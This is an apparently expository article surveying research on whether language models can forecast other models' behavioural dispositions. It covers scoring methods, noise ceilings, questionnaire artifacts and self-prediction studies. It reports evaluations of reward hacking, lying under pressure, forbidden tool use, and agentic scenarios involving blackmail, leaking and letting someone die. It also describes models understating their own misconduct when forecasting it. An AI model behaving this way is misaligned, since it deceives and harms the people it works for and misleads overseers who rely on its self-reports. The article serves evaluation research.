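# Can Language Models Accurately Characterize the Dispositions of Other Models?

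## What a disposition is and how an assessment of it is scored

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, which it learns to do from a very large body of writing. Assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are language models that developers have trained further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. Two assistants can have learned roughly the same facts and still behave differently. For example, one may drop a correct answer as soon as a user objects, while another keeps it. Developers and outside researchers want to know about such tendencies before they rely on a model. They often use another language model to make the assessment, because there are far more conversations than people can read. How much to trust the assessment depends on how well it matches the assessed model's measured behavior.

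The target model is the model being assessed. A peer assessment is another model's forecast, score or description of the target's behavior. A judge is a model that scores or compares models' output or behavior. Peer assessment takes four main forms. In forecasting, a model predicts how often the target will do something. In text recognition, a model names the model that wrote a passage or picks out its own writing. In transcript scoring, a judge grades records of the target's conversations for a trait such as flattery or deceit. In investigation, a model questions and tests the target over many turns and then reports how it behaves.

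These tasks require different abilities, so success at one is weak evidence of success at another. A model might recognize Claude's prose from a paragraph without being able to predict how often Claude breaks a rule under pressure. It might also rank answers by quality without being able to do either.

### Dispositions as rates

In psychology, a "behavioral disposition" is an underlying tendency that shapes how a person responds in social situations. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman et al., 2026) applies the term to language models. A model's disposition can be expressed as the rate at which it acts in a certain way under certain conditions.

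Sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user at the expense of the truth, is a simple example of a disposition. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) measures it by asking a model 20 multiple-choice exam questions in each subject. After the model answers, the user insists that a different option is correct. The model's rate for a subject is the share of its initially correct answers that it then abandons. Each subject is one condition, meaning one type of situation with its own rate, and the set of rates is a behavior profile of the model.

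Estimating a rate requires sampling several responses to the same prompt, because a model can answer it differently each time. Taubenfeld and colleagues drew 20 responses to every scenario for this reason. A single transcript in which a model lies shows that the model can lie in that situation, but it is little evidence of how often the model does so.

### Getting the order right and getting the level right

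Suppose a target model abandons correct answers at rates of 10, 20, 30 and 40 percent in four subjects, and a second model has to forecast those rates. The forecast can be right or wrong about which subjects have higher rates and, separately, about how common the behavior is overall.

The Pearson correlation (r) measures how closely the forecasts rise and fall with the measured rates. It ranges from −1 to 1 and equals 1 when the two move in exact proportion, even if the forecasts are all too high or too low. Mean absolute error is the average distance between forecast and measurement, regardless of direction. Signed bias is the average of forecast minus measurement, so a negative value means the forecasts understate the behavior on average.

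| Forecast for the four subjects (%) | Correlation | Mean absolute error (points) | Signed bias (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 60, 70, 80 | 1 | 40 | +40 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | none | 25 | −25 |
| 25, 25, 25, 25 | none | 10 | 0 |
| 40, 30, 20, 10 | −1 | 20 | 0 |

The forecast in the top row puts the subjects in perfect order but overstates every rate by 40 points. A tester who only wants to know where to look first could use it, but it would badly mislead someone deciding whether the model is fit for release. The forecast of 0 throughout doesn't rank the subjects. Its correlation is undefined because the forecast never varies, and Blandfort and Pawar score such cases as zero. Yet its average error is smaller than the top row's, because the true rates happen to be low. A forecaster that answers "never" to every question about bad behavior will look accurate on any target that seldom misbehaves.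 The forecast in the bottom row has no bias but gets the order exactly backwards, so it seems unwise to accept any one of these figures without the others.

Many assessments give each transcript a label, such as "deceptive" or "not deceptive", instead of reporting a rate. When one label is rare, the share of cases on which two raters agree is misleading because much of that agreement could be chance. If a judge and a human each marked 10 of 100 transcripts as deceptive at random, they would still agree on about 82 of them, nearly all by both saying "not deceptive". Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. If the two raters agree on 90 transcripts, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance,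 can also handle several raters, missing ratings and graded scales. On both measures, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Comparisons between judges and human raters often use such measures.

### The noise ceiling

Measured rates also contain error. If a model's true rate in a subject is 30 percent and the tester asks it 20 questions, the measured rate will typically differ from the true rate by about 10 percentage points, which is the whole gap between neighboring subjects in the example above. A forecaster who knew the true rates of 10, 20, 30 and 40 percent would reach a correlation of only about 0.77 with the rates measured from 20 questions per subject. With 200 questions per subject, the correlation rises to about 0.97. The highest correlation a perfect forecast could reach, given this error, is called the noise ceiling.

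The true rates are unknown, so Blandfort and Pawar estimate the ceiling by simulation. They generate two artificial repeat measurements from each measured rate and its number of samples, then correlate the two sets across conditions. The average correlation over 300 repetitions is the reliability of the measurement, and its square root is the ceiling. They take the square root because noise affects both sides of a correlation between two measurements, but only one side of a correlation between a measurement and a perfect forecast. They discard cases with a reliability below 0.5 (a ceiling of about 0.71) because error then outweighs signal.

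A correlation of 0.6 is therefore respectable if the ceiling is 0.75 but middling if it is 0.97. If a target never misbehaves, its rate is zero in every condition and there is no order to predict, so a forecast can be scored only on how close its predicted rates are to zero.

### Why an assessment needs a baseline

A forecaster may achieve a high correlation, even under a high ceiling, without knowing anything specific to the target model. If nearly all assistants give way more readily on moral disputes than on arithmetic, a forecaster that knows only this will do well on almost any target.

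The usual check is a cross-model mean: average the measured rates of other models, condition by condition, and use the result as a forecast for the target. This forecast never consults the target. Its success therefore indicates how much of the target's behavior is common property, and the remainder is what a peer could know about this model in particular. Blandfort and Pawar, whose study compares ways of forecasting behavior across nine evaluations, estimate that remainder as

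1 − (r_pool / c)²

where r_pool is the correlation between the target's measured rates and the cross-model mean, and c is the noise ceiling. Dividing by c removes the effect of measurement error, and squaring turns a correlation into a share of variation. With r_pool at 0.6 and c at 0.9, the ratio is about 0.67 and its square about 0.44, which leaves a model-specific share of about 0.56. A little over half of the reliable differences between conditions would then be particular to the target.

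Blandfort and Pawar's estimates of this share range from about 0.04 for accuracy on exam questions, where models find the same subjects hard, to about 0.97 for tests of whether an agent, a model that acts through software tools, follows a company's policy. We therefore learn little when an assessment fails to beat the cross-model mean on exam questions, because the mean leaves very little to predict, but we learn more when it fails to do so on policy tests.

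The figure is rough, and they use it mainly to rank evaluations. It depends on which models are in the pool, so adding a close relative of the target would probably shrink it. It is also an upper bound on what anyone could report, since some of a model's peculiarities may be stable but leave no evidence a forecaster could detect.

### Whether there is a stable truth to match

All these measures assume that the target has a stable tendency that an assessment can describe correctly. Much of the literature on the "personality" of language models takes this assumption from psychological questionnaires, which researchers give to models as they would to people. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) rigorously test this practice in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*.

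They gave 56 models, 46 with openly available weights and 10 proprietary, a set of 29 instruments, which were questionnaire scales and behavioral tasks. Five instruments came from a 300-item inventory of the "Big Five" personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). The other 24 concerned attitudes to risk and included choices between lotteries. For comparison, they had responses from 20,993 people for the personality inventory and 1,507 people for the risk instruments.

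The test turns on how questionnaires word their items. A neuroticism scale contains forward-keyed items such as "I worry about things" and reverse-keyed ones such as "I keep my cool". Someone with the trait agrees with the former and disagrees with the latter, whereas someone who merely tends to agree will agree with both. Meyer and colleagues write each answer as

x = m + k(θ − m) + b + ε

where m is the midpoint of the scale, θ the trait, b the respondent's bias toward one end of the scale, and ε noise. The sign k is +1 for forward items and −1 for reverse ones. Half the difference between a respondent's two averages then shows how far the trait lies from the midpoint, and half their sum, minus the midpoint, gives the bias. On a five-point scale, a person who averages 4 on forward items and 2 on reverse items has a trait score of 4 and no bias. A model that averages 4 on both has a trait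 score of 3, the exact middle, and a bias of +1.

The two averages are negatively correlated across people (−0.69 to −0.82, depending on the trait) but positively correlated across models (+0.61 to +0.81). Five models gave the same number to every item, but excluding them doesn't change the sign of any correlation. Response bias accounts for 81 to 90 percent of the variance between models on these traits, compared with 9 to 16 percent of the variance between people. Larger open models were not significantly less biased than smaller ones. Proprietary models were less biased than open ones, but as a group they were still more biased than people.

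The bias also explains why earlier studies could report that models answer such questionnaires reliably. The standard statistic, Cronbach's alpha (unrelated to Krippendorff's alpha), rises when answers to the items of a scale correlate with each other. If all the items point the same way, a habit of agreeing produces that correlation just as well as a trait would. On instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items, alpha for the models reached 0.85 to 0.96, which a psychologist would normally read as evidence of a coherent trait. On balanced instruments it dropped sharply, to −0.52 on one behavioral task. Across the 29 instruments, the proportion of reverse-keyed items correlated with the average correlation between items at −0.95 in models, against −0.41 in people. The pattern held across ten ways of asking the questions.

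This is strong evidence against inferring a model's character from a questionnaire designed for humans. It is weaker evidence about dispositions themselves, and Meyer and colleagues warn against concluding that models have none. Many of the items presuppose a body or a social life ("I like to go to parties"), and the study covers only personality and risk. The result also matters for behavioral tests, because the bias appeared in the lottery choices too. If the risky option is always labeled B, a preference for the letter B looks like a taste for risk. A peer assessment could then disagree with the measured rate and be more accurate.

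There is also evidence that models differ in stable ways. In *Machine individuality*, Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) had 10 open-weight models rate more than 100,000 words five times on each of 14 scales, such as pleasantness, concreteness and morality, for a total of 74.9 million ratings. The repetition let them separate a model's particular response to a particular word from what all the models share about that word, the model's general lean toward high or low numbers, and random noise. These particular responses accounted for an average of 16.9 percent of the variation, from 4.8 percent for pleasantness to 34.0 percent for gender associations. They were also consistent across scales. A model's peculiarities on one scale were easier to predict from its own peculiarities on the other 13 than from those of other models, by a factor of 1.7 to 3.4. Rating words is very different from conduct, however,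 and Kriegmair and Wulff leave open whether these differences predict anything a model does in use.

### Questionnaire answers and behavior

Questionnaires might still be useful if the answers correlated with behavior, whatever produces them. Coherent answers do not establish that. Prama, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *Self-reported archetypes and behavioral failures in Large Language Models*, had 22 models rate themselves on 464 scales between opposites such as "kind" and "cruel". They checked whether each model's ratings relate to one another in the way that human ratings of fictional characters do. Correlations with the human pattern were 0.76 to 0.87 for the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok models, and below 0.5 for the Llama, Qwen and OLMo models. Nearly all the models described themselves as knowledgeable and competent. Prama and colleagues contrast these descriptions with well-known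 failures, including court filings with invented citations and a coding agent that deleted a company's database. The contrast suggests a gap between self-description and behavior, but they did not measure the behavior of the models that rated themselves, so they cannot estimate its size.

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, measured both self-reports and behavior. They gave 12 instruction-tuned models a Big Five questionnaire and one on self-control, then tested them for risk-taking, social bias, honesty and sycophancy using tasks adapted from psychology. Only about 24 percent of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52 percent ran in the direction known from research on people, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. When the researchers instructed models to play an agreeable character, self-rated agreeableness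 rose sharply but sycophancy hardly changed.

The comparison is slightly unfair to the models because a trait that consistently predicted a model's behavior, but in the opposite direction to the human pattern, would count as a failure. A forecaster could still use such a trait. Big Five traits are also poor predictors of specific acts in people, with correlations that rarely exceed 0.20.

Several of the same researchers took up that second point in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026). They tested 11 models on four tasks and added questions about the specific behavior each task measured, such as how carefully the model intends to turn over cards in a particular card game. For each model, they varied the sampling settings, the system prompt and the policy described in the questions, then checked whether answers and behavior changed together. The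 correlations therefore measure variation within each model, not differences between models. When the questionnaire and task were in the same conversation, answers to the specific questions correlated with behavior at an average of +0.40 without the social-bias task, about the level found in people, and +0.25 with it. Correlations for Big Five answers stayed near zero.

Much of this depended on the model having its own answers in context. When the task came in a new conversation, the correlation for sycophancy fell from +0.47 to −0.07, while the correlation for honesty fell only from +0.67 to +0.53. For social bias, the correlation was negative both times, at −0.59 and then −0.66. The more firmly a model stated its intention to avoid stereotypes, the more stereotyped its word associations were. Only two of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, kept a clearly positive correlation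 overall.

The collapse on sycophancy happened because the models' behavior was not consistent from one conversation to the next (−0.02), although their statements about themselves were fairly consistent (+0.59). Filling in the questionnaire had apparently changed how the model acted afterward, so anyone measuring a disposition has to count the earlier part of a conversation as part of the condition. A sycophancy rate measured in one kind of conversation may poorly predict the rate in another.

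Taubenfeld and colleagues avoided the problem of matching broad traits to narrow tasks by building the tasks from the questionnaire. They turned statements about empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness into 2,357 everyday dilemmas, each with one course of action that fits the statement and one that goes against it, and had people check the fit. Then they compared how strongly 25 models endorsed the statements with what the same models advised in the dilemmas. They used only dilemmas on which fewer than 70 percent of human raters agreed, so that obvious social norms would not determine the answers. All 25 models placed themselves in the lower half of the impulsiveness scale, but most recommended the impulsive option more than half the time. The size of this mismatch is hard to measure because a score on a seven-point scale and a percentage of choices have no common unit.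 Comparing how the models rank on each measure is more informative, and the models that rated themselves higher on a trait often did not show more of it.

The models were nonetheless quite consistent within any one dilemma. Over 20 repeated responses, they mostly made the same choice more than 90 percent of the time, even where people were evenly split. Leading models from different developers leaned in different directions. When a situation is specified this closely, a forecast can be checked against a definite answer, though that answer can differ between models.

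## Forecasting how another model will behave

Forecasts of a model's behavior are most useful when measuring that behavior is slow or expensive, such as when an agent must complete a long task with many tools. A developer could ask the model how it would act, ask another model, or average the behavior of models already tested. Blandfort and Pawar compared these options and found that the average was the most accurate. Asking the model about itself, given only a description of the situation, was barely better than guessing.

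### The targets and the tests

Blandfort and Pawar measured nine models from six companies. Six are small or mid-size, such as Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-5.4 nano, and three are larger (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro). They ran each larger model both with and without written reasoning before the answer and counted these as separate entries, for a total of 12.

Three of the nine evaluations use multiple-choice exam questions. They measure accuracy, the form of sycophancy described earlier, and reward hacking, which means exploiting the way a task is graded instead of doing the task. In the reward-hacking test, the model sees how many points each option earns, and the highest-scoring option is one it believes is wrong. The reward-hacking rate is how often the model picks that option. DiscrimEval asks for yes-or-no decisions about matters such as loans, jobs and parole, and compares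 the rate of favorable answers for various applicants with the rate for a 40-year-old white man. MASK pressures a model to assert things it denies when asked neutrally.

The other four evaluations test agents. PropensityBench gives an agent a safe tool and a forbidden one that works just as well, then increases the pressure on the agent. Two evaluations use τ²-bench, a simulation in which the agent serves airline customers who keep demanding things the airline's policy forbids. One counts forbidden actions and the other counts handovers to a human colleague. Agentic misalignment uses scenarios from Anthropic in which an agent can commit blackmail, leak documents or leave someone to die.

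The researchers tuned their 15 forecasting methods on one set of conditions, froze the settings, and scored each method once on a separate test set. Of the 13 outcomes they had written down beforehand, nine held, one held in part and three failed, which makes the main results more credible than a comparison of 15 methods would otherwise be. Each correlation rests on only 7 to 33 conditions, so the averages are more trustworthy than any single figure. The averages leave out cases with no reliable variation to predict. For example, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 never misbehaved in the agentic misalignment tests, so the correlations there come only from models that sometimes did.

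### What the forecaster knows

The methods differ in what the forecaster sees and which model the question is about. The table gives the mean correlation between forecast and measured rates for the most informative methods.

| Information | Forecast | Mean correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | Target, about itself | 0.04 |
| Description of the situation | Target, about AI agents in general | 0.16 |
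| Descriptions of two situations | Target, choosing where it is likelier to act that way | 0.22 |
| Target's measured rates in other conditions | Target, about itself | 0.19 |
| Target's measured rates in other conditions | Claude Sonnet 4, about the target | 0.28 |
| Exact test items | Target, about itself | 0.24 |
| Exact test items | Target, about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Exact test items | Other models, each about itself, averaged | 0.35 |
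| Other models' measured rates | Cross-model mean | 0.53 |

Given only a description, the target had to say in how many of 100 such situations it would take the action. The answers often did not vary. On PropensityBench, every model answered zero for every condition. Asking the target to choose between two situations worked better, probably because it could answer without giving an incriminating number.

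Showing the target the exact test items raised the correlation from 0.04 to 0.24. The gain seems to have come from the items themselves, because explaining how a test worked without showing any items improved only the forecasts of exam accuracy. Some forecasts of reward hacking fell sharply with the explanation. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite forecast an average rate of 75 percent from the plain description, but zero when the description defined the behavior as picking a wrong answer for points. The items were less informative for agents because they showed only how an episode began, and the misconduct might come many steps later.

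None of this gain depended on asking about the target. Asking about "capable AI agents in general" on the same items gave 0.28, compared with 0.24 for questions about the target, a difference well within the margin of error. Averaging other models' forecasts about themselves did better still, at 0.35, though part of that advantage may come from averaging, which cancels out individual mistakes. In a fairer comparison that took one model's answers at a time, a model's forecasts about itself predicted other models' behavior almost as well as its own, with correlations of 0.25 and 0.27.

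Blandfort and Pawar also tried running a small experiment instead of asking for a forecast. GPT-5.5 wrote new scenarios from the description, the target responded to them, and the share of responses showing the behavior became the forecast. This was the most expensive method and scored only 0.14 on average, but it scored 0.56 on agentic misalignment, the best of any method. When GPT-5.5 could see the real test prompts, that score fell to 0.27. The new scenarios then copied surface details of the originals, such as an inbox full of emails, but seldom recreated the pressure that provokes misconduct. Targets behaved well in nearly all the imitations of the lethal scenario, even though some had misbehaved in up to 85 percent of the real runs.

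### An outside analyst

The study's most direct test of peer forecasting used Claude Sonnet 4 as an analyst. The researchers told it which model it was assessing, showed it that model's measured rates in some conditions, and had it forecast the rates in others. The target model forecast its own rates from the same record of its behavior. The analyst's forecasts correlated with the measured rates at 0.28 on average, compared with 0.19 for the target's. These averages cover eight evaluations and exclude agentic misalignment, which had no earlier record to show.

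| Evaluation | Target with its own record | Claude Sonnet 4 with the same record | Cross-model mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASK | 0.21 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Reward hacking | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.89 |
| Sycophancy | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.67 |
| PropensityBench | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| τ²-bench, handovers | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.38 |
| Exam accuracy | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.83 |
| DiscrimEval | −0.16 | −0.04 | 0.31 |
| τ²-bench, forbidden actions | 0.15 | −0.12 | −0.09 |

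The analyst did well on MASK, where it could tell from a few examples which kinds of prompt lead a model to lie. Around half of its average lead over the targets comes from that evaluation. It failed to forecast forbidden actions in τ²-bench, which matters more than the size of the failure suggests because models differ most on this test. But its result of −0.12 comes from only seven test conditions, so it can't establish that such forecasts are impossible.

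Claude Sonnet 4's advantage probably came from being better than the average target at extrapolating from a list of rates, rather than from being an outsider. In a further experiment, each of the six smaller models read the record of every model in that group, including its own, and forecast the remaining rates. The correlation was 0.24 when a model read its own record and 0.25 when it read another's. Telling the model whose record it was reading made no difference.

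The record also seems to have been the only source of information about the particular target. When the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 a model's name and no record, it forecast sensible, varied rates, and on PropensityBench its correlation with one target's behavior reached 0.83. But its forecasts for the six smaller models correlated with each other at up to 0.82 and fitted the named model hardly better than the others. The forecasts captured how AI assistants generally behave but little of how these ones differ. The smaller models' forecasts were no more specific to the model named. Their forecasts of exam accuracy correlated with the results at 0.16 when the question gave their own name and 0.15 when it gave another's. All five of the other models forecast Llama 3.3 70B's strengths and weaknesses better than it did.

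A forecaster may also project its own behavior onto the other model. When the smaller models saw the exact exam questions and forecast a named model's accuracy, their answers fitted their own results (0.28) better than the named model's (0.21). Blandfort and Pawar attribute this to the forecaster having to process each question itself, whichever model the forecast is about, so its own difficulty with the question affects its answer. They found this in the tuning data and for exam accuracy, so it may not hold for misconduct. If it does, a model that rarely cheats would tend to underestimate cheating by others.

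Exam accuracy is an ability rather than a disposition, and so is success on math and logic problems. In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*, Todasco (2025) had three models forecast whether six others would solve such problems. Their forecasts were correct 79 to 82 percent of the time, while always predicting each model's more common result would have been correct 86 percent of the time.

A forecaster can also work from training data instead of past behavior. In *Alignment Forecasting* (2026), a model reads descriptions of a target model and a fine-tuning dataset, then forecasts whether fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) will produce a specific failure, such as deception or power-seeking. The failure counts only if the target's answers change more than they would if the same model were trained on harmless data. This threshold serves a similar purpose to the cross-model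 mean, since a forecaster gets no credit for predicting drift that any fine-tuning might cause.

### The cross-model mean as a rival

The cross-model mean reached a correlation of 0.53 without asking the target anything. Its forecasts were also the closest to the measured rates, with an average error of 18 percentage points and almost no overall bias. The target's forecasts from a description were off by 25 points on average and understated the measured rates by 19. Claude Sonnet 4, reading the target's record, did not beat the cross-model mean on any of the eight evaluations. A variant that presented the record as a single block of text reached 0.30 overall and beat the cross-model mean only on forbidden actions in τ²-bench, where both correlations were close to zero.

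A peer model's opinion adds little if the average of other models' test results is available and more accurate. The comparison with that average therefore matters to someone choosing a forecast, even though Blandfort and Pawar don't require self-reports to beat it.

However, the mean is often unavailable because it requires measured rates for several other models in exactly the conditions of interest. A new test has no such data until someone runs it on those models, whereas an analyst needs only the target's rates in related conditions. The mean also works better for typical models than for unusual ones, which are presumably the ones a developer would most want to know about. The mean's average correlation was 0.71 for DeepSeek V4 Pro with reasoning but 0.35 for Claude Sonnet 5 without it.

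The target's self-forecasts may contain information that the mean lacks. After the researchers controlled for the mean, self-forecasts from the exact items still had a correlation of 0.12 with behavior, mostly on DiscrimEval and sycophancy. This correlation could reflect a little self-knowledge, or just careful reading of items on which the other models happened to behave differently. Combining the two forecasts did no better than using whichever was stronger on each evaluation.

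### The flattering shift

Models also forecast different rates when the question was about "you" rather than AI agents in general. In the six evaluations where a high rate is clearly harmful, forecasts from a description were 15 percentage points lower for "you", and forecasts made with the exact items in view were 9 points lower. On exam accuracy, where a high rate reflects well on a model, forecasts from a description were 7 points higher for "you".

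Models usually seem to answer questions about "you" with a statement of policy, such as "I would not", and questions about AI agents in general with an estimate of how often something happens. In a follow-up with the six smaller models, 72 percent of individual answers about "you" were exactly zero, compared with 49 percent of answers about AI agents.

Blandfort and Pawar therefore recommend asking the general question, preferably with the exact items, when nobody can measure the behavior directly. This removes most of the average understatement, but it isn't always more accurate. On reward hacking, answers to the general question overstated the measured rates by 31 points, while answers to the question about "you" understated them by only 2. Across all the evaluations, predictions from a description had a slightly larger average error with the general question (27 points) than with the question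 about "you" (25 points). The researchers added the analysis of the shift after seeing the test results, so it is more exploratory than their main comparisons.

Asking a model about another named model instead of "you" does not reliably avoid the problem. On PropensityBench, the six smaller models forecast zero misconduct for themselves and for every other model the researchers named. They gave varied answers only when the question didn't specify a model. Claude Sonnet 4 gave varied answers about named models too, so some models are more useful than others for forecasting a named model's behavior. A forecast of zero from another model could still reflect a general reluctance to attribute misconduct to a named assistant, so it would be a mistake to take it as reassurance about that assistant.

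### Whether stronger models forecast better

These weaknesses were not clearly smaller in larger models. On the four evaluations that allow a comparison, the larger models' self-forecasts from a description were only 0.02 better than the smaller models'. With the exact items, the correlations were 0.36 for the larger models and 0.32 for the smaller ones. Neither difference is statistically significant. The uncertainty range for the first difference is −0.12 to +0.17, so the data can't rule out a modest improvement. Across all 12 entries, those with higher exam accuracy also tended to make better self-forecasts from a description (a correlation of 0.48), but with so few entries this could easily be chance.

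Written reasoning improved the forecasts from exact items for two of the three larger models. It also improved their answers about AI agents in general, which suggests that the models got better at working out how an assistant would respond to an item rather than at recognizing their own tendencies.

This null result concerns models' forecasts about themselves. The study has much less evidence on whether a stronger analyst would forecast a peer better. The six models that read each other's records were all small or mid-size. The figure of 0.28 comes from a single 2025 model, Claude Sonnet 4, and far more capable models have appeared since, so it doesn't establish a limit on peer forecasting. A current frontier model might do considerably better if given a longer record that included transcripts as well as rates.

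### Whether a model has privileged access to itself

Researchers say a model has privileged access if it has information about its own behavior that other models cannot get by observing it. A peer would then be at a disadvantage in predicting that behavior, however much evidence it saw. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua et al., 2024) introduced a test for privileged access that later studies have adapted. It involves training two models on the behavior of one of them and comparing how well each predicts that behavior in new cases. Both have seen the same evidence, so if the model predicting itself is consistently more accurate, that would suggest it has privileged access.

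For example, the researchers recorded how Llama 3.1 70B responded to a range of prompts, then fine-tuned it on questions about its own responses, such as what the second character of its answer to a certain prompt would be, or whether it would pick the more wealth-seeking of two options. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o on the same number and mix of questions about Llama's responses. Fine-tuning had slightly changed Llama's behavior, so they trained GPT-4o on the fine-tuned Llama's responses, which should have favored GPT-4o if anything. Neither model could write out its reasoning, and the test used types of prompt that had not appeared in training.

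Llama predicted its own responses correctly 48.5 percent of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's responses correctly 31.8 percent of the time. GPT-4o was 49.4 percent accurate at predicting its own responses, and Llama was 36.6 percent accurate at predicting GPT-4o's. Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so general ability can't explain the advantage. GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama leveled off at about 35 percent after 10,000 examples, so more examples didn't close the gap.

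In another experiment, the researchers changed GPT-4o's behavior by fine-tuning it on 1,000 responses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The fine-tuning data included no questions about how GPT-4o would now respond. Its predictions about itself then matched its new behavior 35.4 percent of the time and its old behavior 21.7 percent of the time. A model that had only memorized facts about itself during the earlier training should have kept describing its old behavior.

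The advantage had limits. Models did no better than guessing the most common answer when the feature depended on a long response, such as the main character's name in a story. The advantage also disappeared for sycophancy, the task closest to a disposition. In predicting whether Llama would change its answer after the user challenged it, Llama was right 74.5 percent of the time and GPT-4o 76.5 percent.

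### Similarity as an explanation

A model could predict itself best simply because no other model is as similar to it. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested this with 21 open models. They asked each model which of two sentences was better English, or which of two words better continued a passage, and compared its answers with the probabilities it assigned to those sentences or words. These probabilities directly show which option the model is more likely to produce. The researchers then checked whether a model's answers matched its own probabilities more closely than they matched the probabilities of other models, including near copies that differed only in the random numbers used to start their training.

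The more alike two models were, the better one model's answers matched the other's probabilities. Once the researchers accounted for that similarity, a model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than expected. If this is right, asking a very similar model would be about as informative as asking the target model itself.

Song and colleagues suggest that Binder and colleagues may have found an advantage because they did not control for similarity. This is a fair point, but Song and colleagues also did not train their models to report on themselves, so they did not test whether such training can create an advantage. The models in the earlier study also predicted themselves poorly before training. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) offers an interpretation that fits both results, in which models predict themselves better than they predict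 others because they can draw on concepts they have learned, but this doesn't require any awareness of their own processing.

### Newer tests of self-prediction

Two studies from August 2026 tested predictions of how a model would respond to a change in its prompt, and both found little sign of privileged access. In one example from *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026), GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both predicted that a short misleading addition to the prompt would not change their answer to an arithmetic problem. It changed GPT-5.5's answer in nine of ten trials and Gemini's in all ten.

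Zeng and colleagues then trained models to estimate how often such edits would change an answer, and had Llama and Qwen models predict each other as well as themselves. The Qwen model predicted Llama better than Llama predicted itself, which suggests that general ability mattered more than whether a model was predicting itself. Another pair, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, did show an advantage for self-prediction, so the researchers conclude only that there is no consistent advantage. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) applies the two-model test to similar claims about what would have changed a response. Qwen3-8B learned to predict Llama 3.1 8B as well as Llama predicted itself, and Llama learned to predict Qwen as well as Qwen predicted itself.

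Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, found evidence on the other side using explanations. In one of their tasks, a model reads a patient's profile, decides whether the patient has heart disease and explains the decision. Five other models then predict what it would decide for a similar patient who differs in one or two details. They predict once with the explanation and once without it. The benefit of an explanation is

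(a₁ − a₀) / (1 − a₀)

where a₀ is the predictors' accuracy without the explanation and a₁ their accuracy with it. If an explanation raises accuracy from 80 to 86 percent, it has removed 6 of 20 possible points of error, for a score of 30 percent. Over 7,000 pairs of cases in health, business and ethics, the explanations of 18 models scored between 11 and 37 percent.

To test whether any plausible explanation would help a predictor as much as the target's own, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had made the same decision. The target's own explanation was more useful in all five families they tested, by 1.7 points for Gemma 3 and up to 4.3 points for GPT-5. Some of this advantage may come from written reasoning that only the target could see, but the Gemma models had no such reasoning and still showed an advantage.

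This is good evidence of a real but small difference. For GPT-5, the models' own explanations scored 35.9 percent and the substitutes 31.7 percent. In every family, an outsider's explanation preserved at least 88 percent of the benefit. Depending on the model, about 6 to 15 percent of the target's own explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer.

### How far the tasks explain the disagreement

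The results conflict less than they appear to, because the studies test different kinds of prediction. The second character of an answer depends on one short response to one prompt. As a model reads the prompt, it performs much of the computation that would produce the response, so training may only need to teach it to report a feature of the result. A model cannot get a rate across many situations this way. Blandfort and Pawar propose that no single pass through the network represents such a rate, so a model can only memorize facts about how often it does certain things.

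They call this a hypothesis, but one of their experiments supports the distinction. They trained four models much as Binder and colleagues had. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy at predicting features of single responses rose from 45.8 to 73.6 percent, and Qwen3 30B's from 34.2 to 70.2 percent. These models' forecasts of how often they would behave in certain ways barely improved, with the correlation rising from 0.18 to 0.19 for Llama and from 0.13 to 0.20 for Qwen. Separately training a model on its own measured rates did improve its forecasts of similar rates, but gave little consistent benefit on other tests. It also changed the model's behavior, so the new forecasts may partly describe how the model behaved before the training.

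Mayne and colleagues study a different kind of explanation, which a model gives just after making a decision. It may show how the factors in that case affected the decision. A predictor can use this information to forecast the model's decision in a very similar case, even if the model cannot estimate how often it makes such decisions.

Differences in task don't fully explain when a model has an advantage in predicting its own behavior. The questions about edited prompts also concern single cases, yet the advantage there is absent or inconsistent. They may be harder because the model has to compare its responses to two prompts, as in the sycophancy test where Llama had no lead over GPT-4o. But that wouldn't explain why Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B showed an advantage when Llama did not. For dispositions measured as rates, there is so far little reason to prefer a model's account of itself to a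 forecast by an equally capable peer with the same evidence.

Similarity between models could also explain the positive results. Binder and colleagues compared clearly different models, and Mayne and colleagues took their substitute explanations only from other model families. Repeating either experiment with a near copy of the target would be more decisive. If the copy did as well as the target, the advantage would come from resemblance, and a developer could get the same information from a closely related model.

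## Recognizing which model wrote a text

A model might recognize its own writing even if it predicts its own behavior no better than another model does. Self-recognition is a model's ability to tell its own text from text by others. Researchers test it by showing a model one text and asking whether it is the author, or by showing two and asking which is its own. Model identification is the broader task of naming the model, family or developer that produced a text. Some tests provide a list of candidates, while others require the model to produce the name itself, which is hard if the author appeared after the tested model's training data ends.

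### The signal in the text

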